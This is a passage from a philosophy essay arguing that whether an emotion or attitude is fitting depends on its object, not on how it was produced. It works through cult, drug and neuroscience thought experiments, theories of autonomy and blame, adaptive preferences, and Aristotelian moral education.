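This is harder to accept when the thing she cares about is worthless. Suppose the cult had made Elsa devoted to a cup of mud, and rain washed the mud away. We can understand why she grieves, but it is natural to say that she has lost nothing worth grieving over. Wallin can agree, because he says only that facts about the person are *part* of what makes an emotion fitting. But then the mud's lack of merit must be able to outweigh her devotion to it. If other cares could always make up for that lack, the cult could make her grief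 fitting by implanting enough other cares.

Another response is to count only the cares that are really Elsa's own. If a care is a person's own only when it has the right sort of history, a manipulated origin could make her grief unfitting by disqualifying the care behind it. But this response depends entirely on a theory of authenticity. The stepfather is also a problem for it, because we have to say either that his grief is unfitting or that twenty years of bringing up a child can make a drugged love his own. The second answer is much more plausible, and it means that a bad origin needn't disqualify a care permanently.

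Mason also lets facts about the person matter, but in a more limited way. He describes fittingness as a relation between an object, a person and a response. If you admire an athlete, it may be fitting for you to want to praise her but not to want to emulate her. Suppose the cult left Elsa, at eighty and with bad lungs, determined to play the trumpet like Louis Armstrong. Her wish to honour him might be fitting but her wish to emulate him unfitting. This would be because of her lungs, not the cult, and Daniel would be in the same position at eighty if his lungs were as bad.

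On Mason's account, manipulation can make an emotion too weak or too strong to be fitting. If a drug took away most of Elsa's urge to apologise to a friend she had betrayed, without changing her view of the betrayal, her guilt would be unfitting. It would be just as unfitting if the urge had faded by itself.

### Suitable judges

Some theories explain value in terms of how certain people would respond. In his 1757 essay on taste, David Hume held that the standard of beauty in the arts is the joint verdict of what he called true judges, critics with good sense and delicate perception who have practised on many works, compared them with one another, and freed themselves of prejudice. To explain delicacy, Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste the same wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them,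 but when the barrel is emptied, they find an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom.

A critic's history matters a good deal to Hume. A critic must already have practiced and made comparisons, and prejudices usually come from a person's past. Elsa would make a poor judge when she first leaves the cult. She may have heard few records and compared them with nothing, and the cult has taught her to venerate jazz on principle.

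But this doesn't make her love of jazz unfitting. On a theory like Hume's, it is natural to say that love of jazz is fitting if true judges would love it. You don't have to be a true judge to respond fittingly, just as you don't have to be a doctor to take the right medicine. If the true judges love jazz, then Elsa's response meets the standard, even though the cult's influence keeps her from helping to set it.

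In a 1952 paper, Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can imagine them all vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. None of these conditions concerns how the observer came to be that way.

In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it would survive this. Brandt ruled out rewards, punishments, appeals to somebody's prestige and artificially induced moods, so the therapy can't use the cult's methods. But the test doesn't exclude desires that those methods produced earlier. If Elsa's love depends on false stories about the cult's leader, the facts should dissolve it, but if the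 cult conditioned her so thoroughly that no facts could shift her love, it passes the test.

David Lewis gave a more general definition in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989), on which values are those things of a suitable kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value them. He took conditions to be ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. On this definition, Elsa's brainwashing makes no difference to whether jazz is a value, as long as "we" refers to a large group of which she is only one member.

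Antti Kauppinen applies the idea to fittingness itself, proposing that an attitude is fitting if an ideal subject would endorse it. This is meant to explain why the demon's threat doesn't make the demon admirable. An obvious worry is that a kind ideal subject would want you to admire the demon, because admiring it would save your life. Brunero argues in *Idealization and the Wrong Kind of Reasons* that Kauppinen's reply to an objection Kauppinen foresaw has two problems, and gives counterexamples involving admiration and guilt.

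The word "endorse" is ambiguous in Elsa's case too. An ideal subject who hated brainwashing might refuse to endorse Elsa's having this love, while agreeing that jazz deserves it. Only the judgment about jazz bears on whether her love is fitting. Unless the theory can separate the two judgments, it will count the wrong the cult did to Elsa as a fault in her response to the music.

### If everyone were conditioned

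A judge can correct Elsa's mistakes only if the cult hasn't manipulated the judge too. Suppose somebody puts a chemical in the world's water supply that makes everyone, including everyone born afterwards, love the hum of refrigerators. The chemical gives them no false beliefs. They listen closely and compare one model with another, and some become connoisseurs. But the hum is no better than it is now, and we can suppose it is worthless.

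These people could satisfy most of the theories' conditions. The connoisseurs have practice, delicacy and many comparisons to draw on, and they aren't prejudiced in any ordinary sense. An ideal observer who was "otherwise normal" would love the hum if normal people did. Vivid information wouldn't remove the love, because the love never depended on a mistake. And if Lewis's "we" refers to the people in this story, they would be disposed to value the hum under ideal conditions. So the theories seem to imply that the hum would be valuable and that loving it would be fitting, in which case the manipulation would have made the love fitting just by reaching everyone.

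The obvious repair is to require that the judge's responses not come from manipulation, and so to ask what people would have loved without the chemical. But it is hard to say what an unmanipulated taste in music would be like, since evolution and upbringing shape everyone's taste, and much of their influence has nothing to do with which music is good. Defining manipulation as whatever makes people love things that aren't worth loving would make the theory circular, because the judge was supposed to tell us what is worth loving.

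Defining manipulation as bypassing people's capacity to assess an object doesn't fully solve the problem. If being valuable is just being what people would love under ideal conditions, it isn't clear what this capacity is beyond a disposition to love some things and not others when one knows them well. The chemical gives people a new disposition of that kind.

A different reply still defines value by judges' responses, but holds that something is valuable if we, as we *actually* are, would value it under ideal conditions. People who drank the chemical would love the hum, but we wouldn't, so the hum would still be worthless in their world. Similarly, if a drug made grass look red to everyone, we could still call the grass green, because we use "green" for things that look a certain way to people as they actually are.

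This gives the right verdict about the hum, but Lewis was not satisfied, because we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If we fix the standard by our actual dispositions, we can deny that these things would then have been good, but Lewis thought this only makes the worry harder to express. Had we been different, we would have used the word "value" in the same way, and it would have picked out seasickness and sleaze. The refrigerator connoisseurs can also fix their standard by their actual responses, and if those responses leave out jazz, they will conclude that jazz is worthless in our world. The theory gives us no further reason to think that we are right and they are wrong.

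Also, the reply protects the standard only from manipulation that is hypothetical or still to come. If somebody treated the water a century ago, our actual responses are the conditioned ones, and fixing the standard by them guarantees that whatever we were conditioned to love is worth loving.

Someone who thinks values are relational, as Wallin does, could say that the hum is lovable for the connoisseurs but not for us. That position is consistent, but someone who holds it can't also say that the chemical got the connoisseurs to love something worthless. Anyone who wants to say that has to hold that the hum lacks merit no matter who judges it, and so that its merit never depended on the judges' responses.

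## Brainwashing, conditioning and drugs

Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have long argued about brainwashing, and many conclude that a person's history matters. Their best-known example, from a 1995 book by Alfred Mele, involves two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works long hours and has no outside interests, while Beth wants a rounded life and limits the time she gives to philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has her brain manipulated without her knowledge. Afterwards Beth has exactly Ann's values, and she drops her other interests and devotes herself to her work.

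Mele calls Ann and Beth psychological twins, but he thinks only Ann is autonomous. Since their minds are now alike, he looks for the difference in how they came by their values. He therefore adopts a historical condition, which is a requirement on how an attitude came about. If Beth's history makes her devotion to philosophy less autonomous than Ann's, it may also make that devotion less fitting.

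### Bypassing and resistance

On Mele's account, a person doesn't authentically hold a value if she is "compelled*" to have it, where the asterisk marks a technical sense of the word. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, breaks this kind of compulsion into four parts:

1. The person came to have the value through an outside force that bypassed her capacities for self-control, such as her ability to reflect critically on what she values.
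2. She cannot get rid of the value or weaken it.
3. She didn't arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has no other values that would support her endorsing this one, apart from values that were themselves compelled*.

In the second part, Mele says that the person is "practically unable" to shed the value. Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History* that this means her own psychology stops her from bringing about the conditions in which she would lose it, and those conditions won't come about in any other way.

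Beth seems to meet all four parts of Mele's condition, but it isn't clear that Elsa does. The cult bypassed her capacities, and she didn't ask it to. But if a few months away from the cult would let her drop her love of jazz whenever she chose, she isn't compelled* to love it, and Mele's condition gives no reason to call the love inauthentic. Hyun's definition would still exclude it, as it does any value with a history of manipulation.

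Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) relies more on the person's own response. Roughly, he counts a desire as autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as uncontrollable rage or a hallucinogenic drug, and her reflection must not be irrational or self-deceived. Beth would presumably have resisted if she had found out what the dean was planning, so her new devotion fails this test.

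Christman's test doesn't rule out in advance any method of producing desires. He says that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. A woman who sought out Elsa's cult because she wanted it to remake her tastes might therefore pass.

In later work, Christman asked whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Weimer objects that Beth's response would come from the mind she has now. She now values philosophy as much as Ann does, so she might read the dean's file and feel grateful. Killmister is more sympathetic to Christman. Someone indoctrinated in only part of her outlook can still test that part against the rest of her beliefs. If the indoctrination shaped her whole outlook, Killmister argues, we can reject her own verdict only by supposing that she has a hidden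 true self untouched by society.

Killmister's main objection to Mele is about children. Most of us could not stop caring about evidence and reasons if we tried, and other people instilled this care in us before we could assess it, so it looks compelled*. The fourth part of Mele's definition seems to avoid this result, because an adult can endorse her own respect for evidence. Killmister thinks it does not, because she would have to use that same respect in deciding to endorse it.

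This may or may not refute Mele's account of autonomy, but it does seem decisive against using his condition as a condition on fittingness. Trust in a sound proof is fitting if anything is, and it is still fitting if someone's parents made her unable to give it up.

### Frankfurt and present structure

Harry Frankfurt denies that history matters in this way and starts from the structure of a person's desires. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, describes Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who will take his drug whatever he thinks about his addiction but is happy to have the desire that moves him. Because he identifies with the desire, it is his own, and he can be responsible for acting on it. Another addict has an equally strong craving but hates it and feels overpowered by it, so she may not be fully responsible for taking the drug.

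Frankfurt thinks that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is then responsible for the choices the new character leads to. Circumstances outside our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt considers it irrelevant whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's plans.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reply that views like Frankfurt's, which they call "mesh theories", are incomplete. These views require only a match between the desires that move a person and the desires she wants to be moved by, and a brainwasher could produce both. Frankfurt's critics also ask what gives the higher desire its authority to represent the person. If that authority depends on a still higher desire, the same question applies to that desire.

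These philosophers are partly answering different questions. Mele sets a condition for authentically possessing a value, which he takes to be necessary for autonomy. Christman sets one for a desire to be autonomous. Frankfurt asks whether a desire is the person's own and whether she is morally responsible for acting on it. Fischer and Ravizza are also concerned with responsibility.

Weimer uses a case from Mele to show that someone can develop a desire autonomously without autonomously keeping it. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction first-hand. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to lose the craving, but she can't.

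None of these conditions depends on whether the object of the attitude is good, and Mele and Christman both leave this out deliberately. Mele rejects a theory on which the autonomy of a value depends partly on whether there are reasons, independent of the person, for identifying with it. He thinks it departs too far from the idea of self-rule. Christman similarly says that requiring objectively good reasons would disconnect autonomy from the decisions and judgements of real people. So even if philosophy is the best possible use of Beth's time, neither would call her devotion to it autonomous for that reason.

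It would be odd to accept this and then assume, without argument, that Beth's lack of autonomy tells us something about philosophy or about how well her devotion suits it, and her story contains no such argument. She seems to have lost control over her own life. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, philosophers disagree about why people like her seem unfree. Some think we are responding to their lack of ultimate control over what they do, and others think we are responding to the damage that manipulation does to their psychological capacities. Either way, we are responding to a fact about Beth, and we could do so without having any opinion about philosophy.

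### Blame for attitudes that somebody implanted

Appealing to responsibility looks like a more promising way to show that history affects fittingness, because blame can itself be fitting or unfitting. If we shouldn't resent a person for values that somebody else implanted in them, then a fact about the past has made resentment unfitting.

In Angela Smith's theory, responsibility for an attitude does not depend on how the person acquired it. She holds that people are answerable for attitudes that reflect their judgements about what matters, even though they never chose those attitudes, and that they are blameworthy for any such attitude that violates a moral norm. Smith sets aside attitudes implanted by a mad scientist because she thinks they would be detached from the person's own judgements.

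Miller replies in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History* with a case in which the scientists are more thorough. Jason is a kind young man who has devoted his life to charity. One night neuroscientists implant a new set of values in his brain and remove any old values that conflict with the new ones, but leave his memories alone. In the morning he is surprised to find that he thinks the world would be better without the "weaklings" he used to help. He supposes that he has finally seen the truth. His new values fit together, his contempt for people in need reflects them, and he could defend the contempt if challenged. But for a year no reflection or experience could make him give the values up.

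Smith's theory implies that Jason is blameworthy for his contempt, and Miller thinks this is wrong. He proposes that a person is not blameworthy for an attitude or value if she acquired it in a way that completely bypassed her rational capacities and has been unable to shed it ever since. He adds that she is blameworthy for an attitude only if she is blameworthy for the judgement it reflects.

The verdict on Jason depends heavily on his inability to shed his new values. Miller considers a version of the story in which Jason is stuck with them for fifteen years, and argues that if he isn't blameworthy at the start, the passage of time alone can't make him so. Twenty years of bringing up a child plausibly did make the stepfather's love his own, though it began with a drugged cup of coffee, but unlike Jason he could have stopped loving the girl at any point and didn't. Miller allows that a person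 may become responsible for an implanted value that he could have rejected but kept.

Talbert disagrees about blame. In another of Mele's stories, Beth's manipulators turn her into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably resent her, because resentment is a response to ill will and hers is real, wherever it came from. Michael McKenna, who remains undecided, suggests that we may hesitate to blame people like Beth because doing so seems to ignore how badly somebody has wronged them. He points out that we can acknowledge that wrong and still hold them responsible.

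Miller's verdict about Jason on the first morning is the more natural one. A friend who knew the whole story would probably be horrified for him rather than indignant with him. But Talbert is right that Jason's contempt is more than a twitch, and that the people he despises have something to object to.

If Miller is right, resentment of Jason is unfitting because of something that happened to Jason, who is the object of the resentment. Defenders of the object view can accept this. They need only say that being blameworthy is a partly historical property, like being a veteran or a forgery. It doesn't follow that the history of the person who feels the resentment affects whether it is fitting. If the neuroscientists implanted resentment in a woman whose landlord had knowingly cheated her, her resentment of him would be fitting.

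Miller also separates being blameworthy from being bad. He says that Jason is now callous and cruel, and that Jason's judgement about weak people is the kind that makes someone a morally bad person, although Jason isn't to blame for it. This requires Miller to assess the content of Jason's values regardless of what the neuroscientists did. We do much the same when we call Jason's contempt unfitting. People in need don't merit contempt, and they still wouldn't if Jason had reached his opinion of them after years of study.

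### Implanted admiration for kindness

Most of the famous examples combine a bad method with a bad or doubtful result, so it is hard to tell which we are reacting to. To separate them, we need a case in which the manipulators implant something good. Suppose the same neuroscientists visit Victor, who has despised kindness all his life and thinks only fools help strangers. When he wakes up, he admires kind people. We can also add a bully who came to admire ruthlessness on his own. The table lists verdicts on whether each attitude is fitting and whether it is authentic by Mele's standard, assuming the men can't shed the implanted ones.

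| | The object merits approval | The object does not merit approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody implanted the approval** | Jason's original admiration for kindness: fitting and authentic | The bully's admiration for ruthlessness: unfitting but authentic |
| **Somebody implanted it** | Victor's new admiration for kindness: fitting but inauthentic | Jason's new approval of letting the weak die out: unfitting and inauthentic |

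Victor's admiration is fitting even though manipulation produced it. Suppose that on his first day he sees a nurse stay long after her shift to sit with a dying man who has no family, and he is moved. She deserves admiration from anyone in the ward, and what was done to Victor the night before doesn't make her less admirable. He is now judging her correctly, after years of misjudging people like her.

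The case is still uncomfortable, partly because Victor deserves no credit for his change of heart, whereas someone who had struggled to overcome such contempt might deserve a lot. The neuroscientists also had no right to change him, and he was lucky, because they could just as easily have made him admire cruelty. These complaints are reasonable, but like the complaint that the cult wronged Elsa, they aren't about the object of the attitude, which here is the nurse.

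Victor's admiration for the nurse need not be hollow just because neuroscientists implanted in him a general readiness to admire kindness. It would be hollow, in a sense, and badly based, if he felt approval whenever he heard the word "kindness" but had no idea what was good about it. But he may instead notice that the nurse lowers her voice and doesn't look at her watch, and be unimpressed by a visitor who makes a show of holding the patient's hand. His admiration for this nurse would then come from what he sees her do, and it would seem as well based as anyone's.

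Victor's admiration of kindness seems fitting even if we set aside our gladness that the world has one more admirer of kindness. To rely on that gladness would be to mistake a benefit for merit, as in the demon case. We can test this with an example where less is at stake. If the neuroscientists had instead left Victor with an eye for beautiful chess combinations, his delight in a brilliant queen sacrifice would seem just as fitting, although nobody is better off for it. It would seem fitting even if he gave up his job to play chess and was ruined.

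Finally, suppose that doctors offer to restore Victor's old contempt. There may be a strong case for letting them, since the contempt was his and nobody asked him before taking it away. But they would be restoring an attitude that kind people don't merit. Anyone who thinks that fittingness requires an authentic history has to say that the operation would remove an unfitting attitude. That seems to leave the nurse out of consideration altogether.

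The example relies on our already knowing that kindness is admirable. We may be less sure that jazz is good, and learning that a cult produced somebody's love of it could reasonably make us less confident that the love is fitting. That discovery would change our evidence about jazz without changing its merit.

### Choosing the drug yourself

Elsa, Beth and Victor had no say in what happened to them. People who take drugs to change how they feel often choose to, which removes one objection to the resulting emotions. Wasserman and Liao (2008), in *Issues in the Pharmacological Induction of Emotions*, argue that drug-induced emotions can feel authentic and need not be any less our own than emotions that arise naturally. They accept that someone who takes such a drug may lose a chance to learn about herself, or may be acting narcissistically or treating herself as a mere means, but think that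 in some circumstances none of these concerns arises.

On one account, an emotion can be authentic without being spontaneous. After an argument, you might deliberately remind yourself of your partner's good qualities until you feel affectionate again, and that affection is no less authentic. The account suggests four requirements: an authentic emotion typically changes when the facts change, leaves room for other emotions, is in proportion to its object, and doesn't leave the person feeling alienated from herself.

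Requiring emotions to be proportionate is very close to requiring them to be fitting, and requiring them to change with the facts helps keep them fitting. If a pill made someone as delighted by a new stapler as by a friend's recovery, her delight in the stapler would violate both requirements. But it would do so because staplers don't merit that much delight, and a naturally excitable person who felt the same way would be making the same mistake.

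David Pugmire imagines two colleagues, Nick and Rick, who quarrel constantly until they take a drug called Amity and begin to like each other. Pugmire calls their affection "factitious" because it doesn't rest on any change in what they believe about each other. That is a plausible complaint about the basis of their affection, but whether the affection is fitting depends on what the two men are like. If Rick is funny and loyal, and irritation had kept Nick from enjoying his company, the drug has made Nick's attitude fit Rick better than it did before.

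Something like this may happen outside thought experiments. In a book about the antidepressant Prozac, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess. Her father died when she was twelve and her mother became severely depressed, so Tess took charge of the family. She saw all nine of her younger siblings into stable jobs and marriages and built a career in business, yet she felt worthless. She became confident on Prozac, and when she stopped taking it she said she no longer felt like herself.

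Some philosophers would call Tess's confidence on Prozac authentic simply because she recognised it as her own. Another of Kramer's patients, Philip, felt fine on the drug but hated it. He found his good mood phony given his unhappy past, and was relieved to get his bitterness back. If the standard is what the person feels, his good mood was not authentic.

That standard doesn't tell us whether their emotions were fitting. Tess's sense of worthlessness clearly didn't match what she had done, and it would have been unfitting even if she had kept regarding it as her real self. Moderate self-respect was fitting, and a pill helped her move towards it. Perhaps the drug lifted a depression that had been interfering with her capacity to assess herself, rather than bypassing that capacity. Her achievements merited respect either way. Drugs can also move people away from fitting emotions. Some of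 Kramer's patients knew that a friend's loss called for sadness but could not feel any.

Choosing the cause of an attitude therefore helps with its authenticity but not with its fit. Suppose you take a pill to make yourself value the demon's cup of mud. You arranged the bypassing yourself, so by Mele's definition you aren't compelled* to value the mud, but it is still worthless. *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* restates Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu's proposal that drugs for couples should support a considered decision to stay with a partner instead of directly producing love. This protects the couple's choice but doesn't settle how lovable either of them is.

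### Sour grapes

Sometimes a person adjusts her own attitudes to what she can get, without anyone manipulating her. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls such preferences "adaptive" and uses them to argue against utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if we keep him away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them.

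Elster thought that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but that deliberately shaping one's character to suit one's circumstances can be. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds it hard to see how Elster can tell the two apart. The difference can't just be that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, because most preferences do, including the desire to eat when hungry. Colburn's answer is that a person with an adaptive preference is *necessarily* unaware of what explains it. The fox in the fable, for example, couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour while admitting that he thinks so because he can't reach them. Colburn argues that such covert influence undermines autonomy because the person hasn't really decided for herself what to want.

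Whether an adaptive attitude is fitting depends on details that Elster's definition leaves open. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, compares versions of the fable in which the fox copes in different ways. In one version he declares that he has no taste for grapes. In others he decides that these grapes are unripe, or that grapes are food for the lower classes.

A fox who decides that ripe grapes are sour is mistaken about them, and his disdain is unfitting. But he need not be mistaken if he has lost his taste for grapes. The grapes still merit a hungry fox's enthusiasm, but he doesn't attribute anything false to them by feeling none, just as Daniel doesn't misjudge the good music he has never come to love.

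Bovens also describes someone who wants a cigarette, finds the shop closed, and says that smoking is bad for her anyway. Her disapproval of smoking has the same disreputable origin as the fox's disdain, since she would have forgotten about her health if the shop had been open. Her disapproval is still fitting, because smoking is bad for her and she already knew that before she went to the shop.

Colburn reports that in 1992 Bovens drew the line between sour grapes and character planning differently. The fox changes his ranking of these grapes without reconsidering what makes food worth eating, while someone who plans her character can change her reasons along with her ranking. Colburn agrees with critics who think this misses some kinds of adaptive preference. Bovens's proposal seems to be mainly about whether a preference is well based, while Colburn's is about whether the person has decided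 on it for herself. A preference could pass either test and still be for something bad.

Real adaptive preferences are often more troubling than the fox's. Bovens warns that a badly underpaid worker may develop simple tastes when she should ask for a raise. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that although such preferences have attracted much criticism, few commentators want to disregard them completely.

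The underpaid woman may have come to enjoy lentil soup and long walks, and her enjoyment is fitting if the soup is good and the walks are pleasant. She may also have come to think well of her wage. If the wage is unfair, this approval is unfitting. Both attitudes came from the same adjustment to a lack of money, so their origin can't be what makes one fitting and the other not.

### What is good for Elsa

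Elster's challenge was about welfare, where the origin of an attitude more plausibly matters. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, closely connects a person's welfare with her happiness or satisfaction with her life. But he requires the satisfaction to be authentic, meaning that it is autonomous and she is adequately informed. On his view, a woman who is sincerely content with an abusive marriage because she has been trained to expect nothing better isn't necessarily doing well.

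Elsa's satisfaction with her life as a jazz lover could fail this test as well. If the cult produced it by overriding her judgement, or if she is satisfied only because she doesn't know what the cult did, Sumner has a reason not to count it towards her welfare. A hedonist would disagree and count all her pleasure in the music, whatever caused it. Someone who thinks it is good for people to love excellent things might count her love of jazz too, provided jazz is excellent. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that how Sumner sets out the conditions of authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism about welfare.

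Even if Sumner's own conditions need work, there is a good reason for a theory like his to take origins into account. On such a theory, Elsa's assessment of her life helps to determine how well her life is going *for her*. If the cult has replaced her assessment with its own, the verdict may no longer be hers, and so may not help to determine this. Her assessment of a record, by contrast, doesn't help to make the record good.

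Elsa's love of jazz might therefore be fitting even if her life with it isn't good for her. Suppose the music is superb, but she has given up a medical career she valued to spend every evening at the cult's listening sessions. Her sister may be right to wish none of it had happened. In deciding whether to be glad for Elsa, the sister has to consider the cult, because she would be glad about Elsa's life, which includes it. But if Elsa plays her a record, she can judge whether it deserves to be loved by listening to it, without considering the cult.

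## Education and the line between teaching and manipulation

Parents teach a three-year-old to share long before she can judge whether sharing is good. They praise her for handing over the toy digger and frown when she snatches it back. By the time she is old enough to ask why people should share, she already approves of sharing. If a manipulated origin could make approval unfitting, we would need to know whether her parents' teaching was manipulation.

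The definition of a manipulated origin doesn't separate teaching from manipulation in young children. A three-year-old has barely any capacity to assess sharing, so there is little for her parents to bypass or exploit when they teach her to share. If teaching her still counts as bypassing that capacity, then most people's approval of sharing, honesty and kindness began in manipulation, and nearly all of it would be unfitting. If it doesn't count because the capacity isn't there yet, then a sect that teaches three-year-olds to despise outsiders doesn't manipulate them either.

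Training is also one of the main ways people get better at seeing value. A girl who grows up in a restaurant kitchen may taste that a sauce is flat when the customers are happy with it. Someone whose parents always asked how the other child felt may hear the cruelty in a joke that the rest of the table finds harmless. Aristotle went further, holding that beautiful things appear as they truly are only to a person of good character, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains. He also thought that good character depends heavily on upbringing. If he was right, people need a certain kind of history before their approval is reliably fitting, and much of that history happens before they can agree to it.

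### Learning to enjoy the right things

Aristotle held that we become just by doing just acts, as we become builders by building, a process he called habituation. It is easy to see how practice could make someone share regularly, but harder to see how it could teach them what is good about sharing.

Burnyeat (1980) gives the best-known answer in *Aristotle on learning to be good*. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that an action is just, and someone who also has "the because" understands why. A child starts by taking her parents' word that sharing is just. They guide her into sharing, and by doing it she finds out for herself that they were right. Burnyeat thinks she hasn't really learned this until she enjoys sharing for what is good about it. She learns why it is just later, perhaps from lectures like Aristotle's.

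On this reading, habituation is a way of finding something out, and Aristotle lists it with perception and induction as a source of starting points for inquiry. The parents' praise would then work like the enthusiasm of Daniel's friend.

According to *Aristotle's Political Science and the Training in Pleasures and Pains* (Staysa, 2023), Sarah Broadie and Marta Jimenez think a good person enjoys sharing because she already grasps that it is good, whereas Burnyeat thinks she learns that it is good by enjoying it. Jimenez adds that only people who already know and love an activity can feel the special pleasure of doing it well, so a beginner can't first learn the activity's value from that pleasure.

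If enjoyment were enough to reveal value, Elsa's cult could give her a drug that made her enjoy jazz, and she would then have "discovered" that jazz is good. Burnyeat can reply that the learner has to enjoy just acts *for their justice*, which no drug guarantees. But feeling that you have discovered something doesn't show that it is true, since the sect's children may also come to enjoy despising outsiders and feel that they have found out for themselves that outsiders are contemptible.

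Other scholars disagree about how much a learner discovers through habituation. Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, rejects the reading that habituation already teaches people to recognise noble acts and enjoy their nobility. *The Learner’s Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* defends the idea that practice brings discovery, and denies that learners must start with virtuous motives. For example, a boy who shares only for the praise might still notice how pleased the other child is.

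The fittingness of the child's approval doesn't depend on which of them is right about Aristotle. If her parents used only praise and shame, and she has never noticed what is good about sharing, her approval of sharing is badly based, but it is still fitting because sharing merits approval.

### Peters and the courtyard of habit

The philosopher of education R. S. Peters named the general problem "the paradox of moral education" and discussed it in *Reason and Habit* (1974). We want children to grow up to think for themselves about how to act, but they can't do so in their most formative years. Peters wrote that they must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

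*Educating for Autonomy* (Abdullayeva, 2020) explains why Peters thought habit and tradition were both unavoidable. He had learned from the psychologists Piaget and Luria that giving young children reasons for rules has very little effect, so adults have to rely on habit. Peters used Michael Oakeshott's distinction between a "language" and its "literature" to explain why they also have to rely on tradition. A chemistry textbook belongs to the literature of chemistry, while the language is the way chemists think. Adults hope to pass on the language of thinking for oneself, but can do so only through a literature that other people wrote.

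Harðarson (2021) argues in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* that the paradox of moral education, though not a logical paradox, is a dilemma for broadly Aristotelian accounts because Aristotle didn't explain in detail how habituation leads to autonomy. In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani denies that there is a paradox. She argues that one would arise only if habituation were mindless and finished before reasoning started, whereas Aristotle thought it should continue into adulthood. Her test case is teaching children to say "please" and "thank you". This is the good habit most likely to be unreflective, yet she argues that the way parents usually teach it encourages critical reflection.

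Peters's own solution was that habits can be intelligent. Abdullayeva's example is a person who takes off her shoes at the front door without thinking but knows that this keeps the floor clean. She could presumably also work out that she should keep them on when there is broken glass in the hall.

Abdullayeva replies that an intelligent habit may still not be the person's own. A woman with a religious upbringing may question her doctrines, defend them well and adapt them to new situations, and still owe all of them to her parents. Even a habit of critical reflection can feel foreign. John Stuart Mill's father and Jeremy Bentham trained him in it from early childhood, and Abdullayeva takes his later depression as a sign that he didn't identify with what they had taught him.

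Robert Noggle thinks it is impossible for every authentic attitude to grow out of an earlier authentic one, because a child would then have to create herself. He therefore counts the first self that an upbringing produces as authentic. This includes the self of a woman he calls Olivia, whose sexist society raises her to believe that women are naturally subservient, because on his view she had no better self for her upbringing to suppress. Abdullayeva answers that if Olivia can't resist her desire to be submissive, she isn't autonomous, whether or not she ever had another self.

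Olivia's approval of women's subservience is unfitting whichever of them is right, because subservience doesn't merit approval. Mill's respect for careful reasoning was presumably fitting even in the months when it felt foreign to him.

### Two classrooms

Some line between teaching and indoctrination might still separate fitting from unfitting approval. The usual criteria are what the teacher teaches, how, with what aim, and how open the pupils are to reasons afterwards. We can test these criteria on two imaginary classrooms.

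Mrs Hale teaches five-year-olds to share. The children cut the cake for one another at snack time, and she praises the ones who cut it fairly. When a boy asks why he can't keep the big piece, she tells him to look at the girl who got the small one. Mr Voss teaches five-year-olds to love a General who jails his critics. They sing about the General every morning, and the loudest singer gets a sweet. A child who asks what the General has done has to stand in the corner.

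The lessons differ in content, since sharing merits approval and the General doesn't merit love. Looking at content gives the right answer about whether the children's attitudes are fitting, but only because it means considering the objects of those attitudes and ignoring their origin. Content is also a poor test for indoctrination. If a colleague of Mr Voss's used songs, sweets and the corner to teach sharing, we would probably still call it indoctrination, even though the children's approval of sharing would be fitting.

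Method looks more promising, but a rule against everything except giving reasons would forbid Mrs Hale's praise as well as Mr Voss's sweets. Kelters's *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions* (2022) offers a better rule for moral dispositions, his term for the tendencies that determine how people act in moral matters. He imagines two versions of Huckleberry Finn, who both help the slave Jim escape while believing that they shouldn't. One is moved by seeing Jim's humanity and the state he is in. The other arrives late at an abolitionist meeting, misses all the speeches, and gets carried away by the closing chant of "Down with slavery!" We are glad that both help Jim, but the way the first one changed seems better.

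Kelters concludes that influences on our moral dispositions should work by showing us reasons for the change, which he calls the "rationalizability requirement". Wherever anything else causes the change, he argues, some brainwashing has occurred. Other considerations can outweigh the requirement, so it might be right to save an addict with an empty slogan if nothing else would work.

The requirement seems to favour Mrs Hale, because the unhappy face of the girl with the small piece is a reason to cut the cake fairly, whereas a catchy tune is no reason to love the General. However, Kelters exempts young children, because they can't yet respond to reasons in the way he wants to protect. He notes that parents routinely tell children that a favourite cartoon character does things a certain way, and that the same trick played on adults is close to propaganda. The exemption is sensible, but it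 means his requirement doesn't apply to Mr Voss's lessons until the pupils are older.

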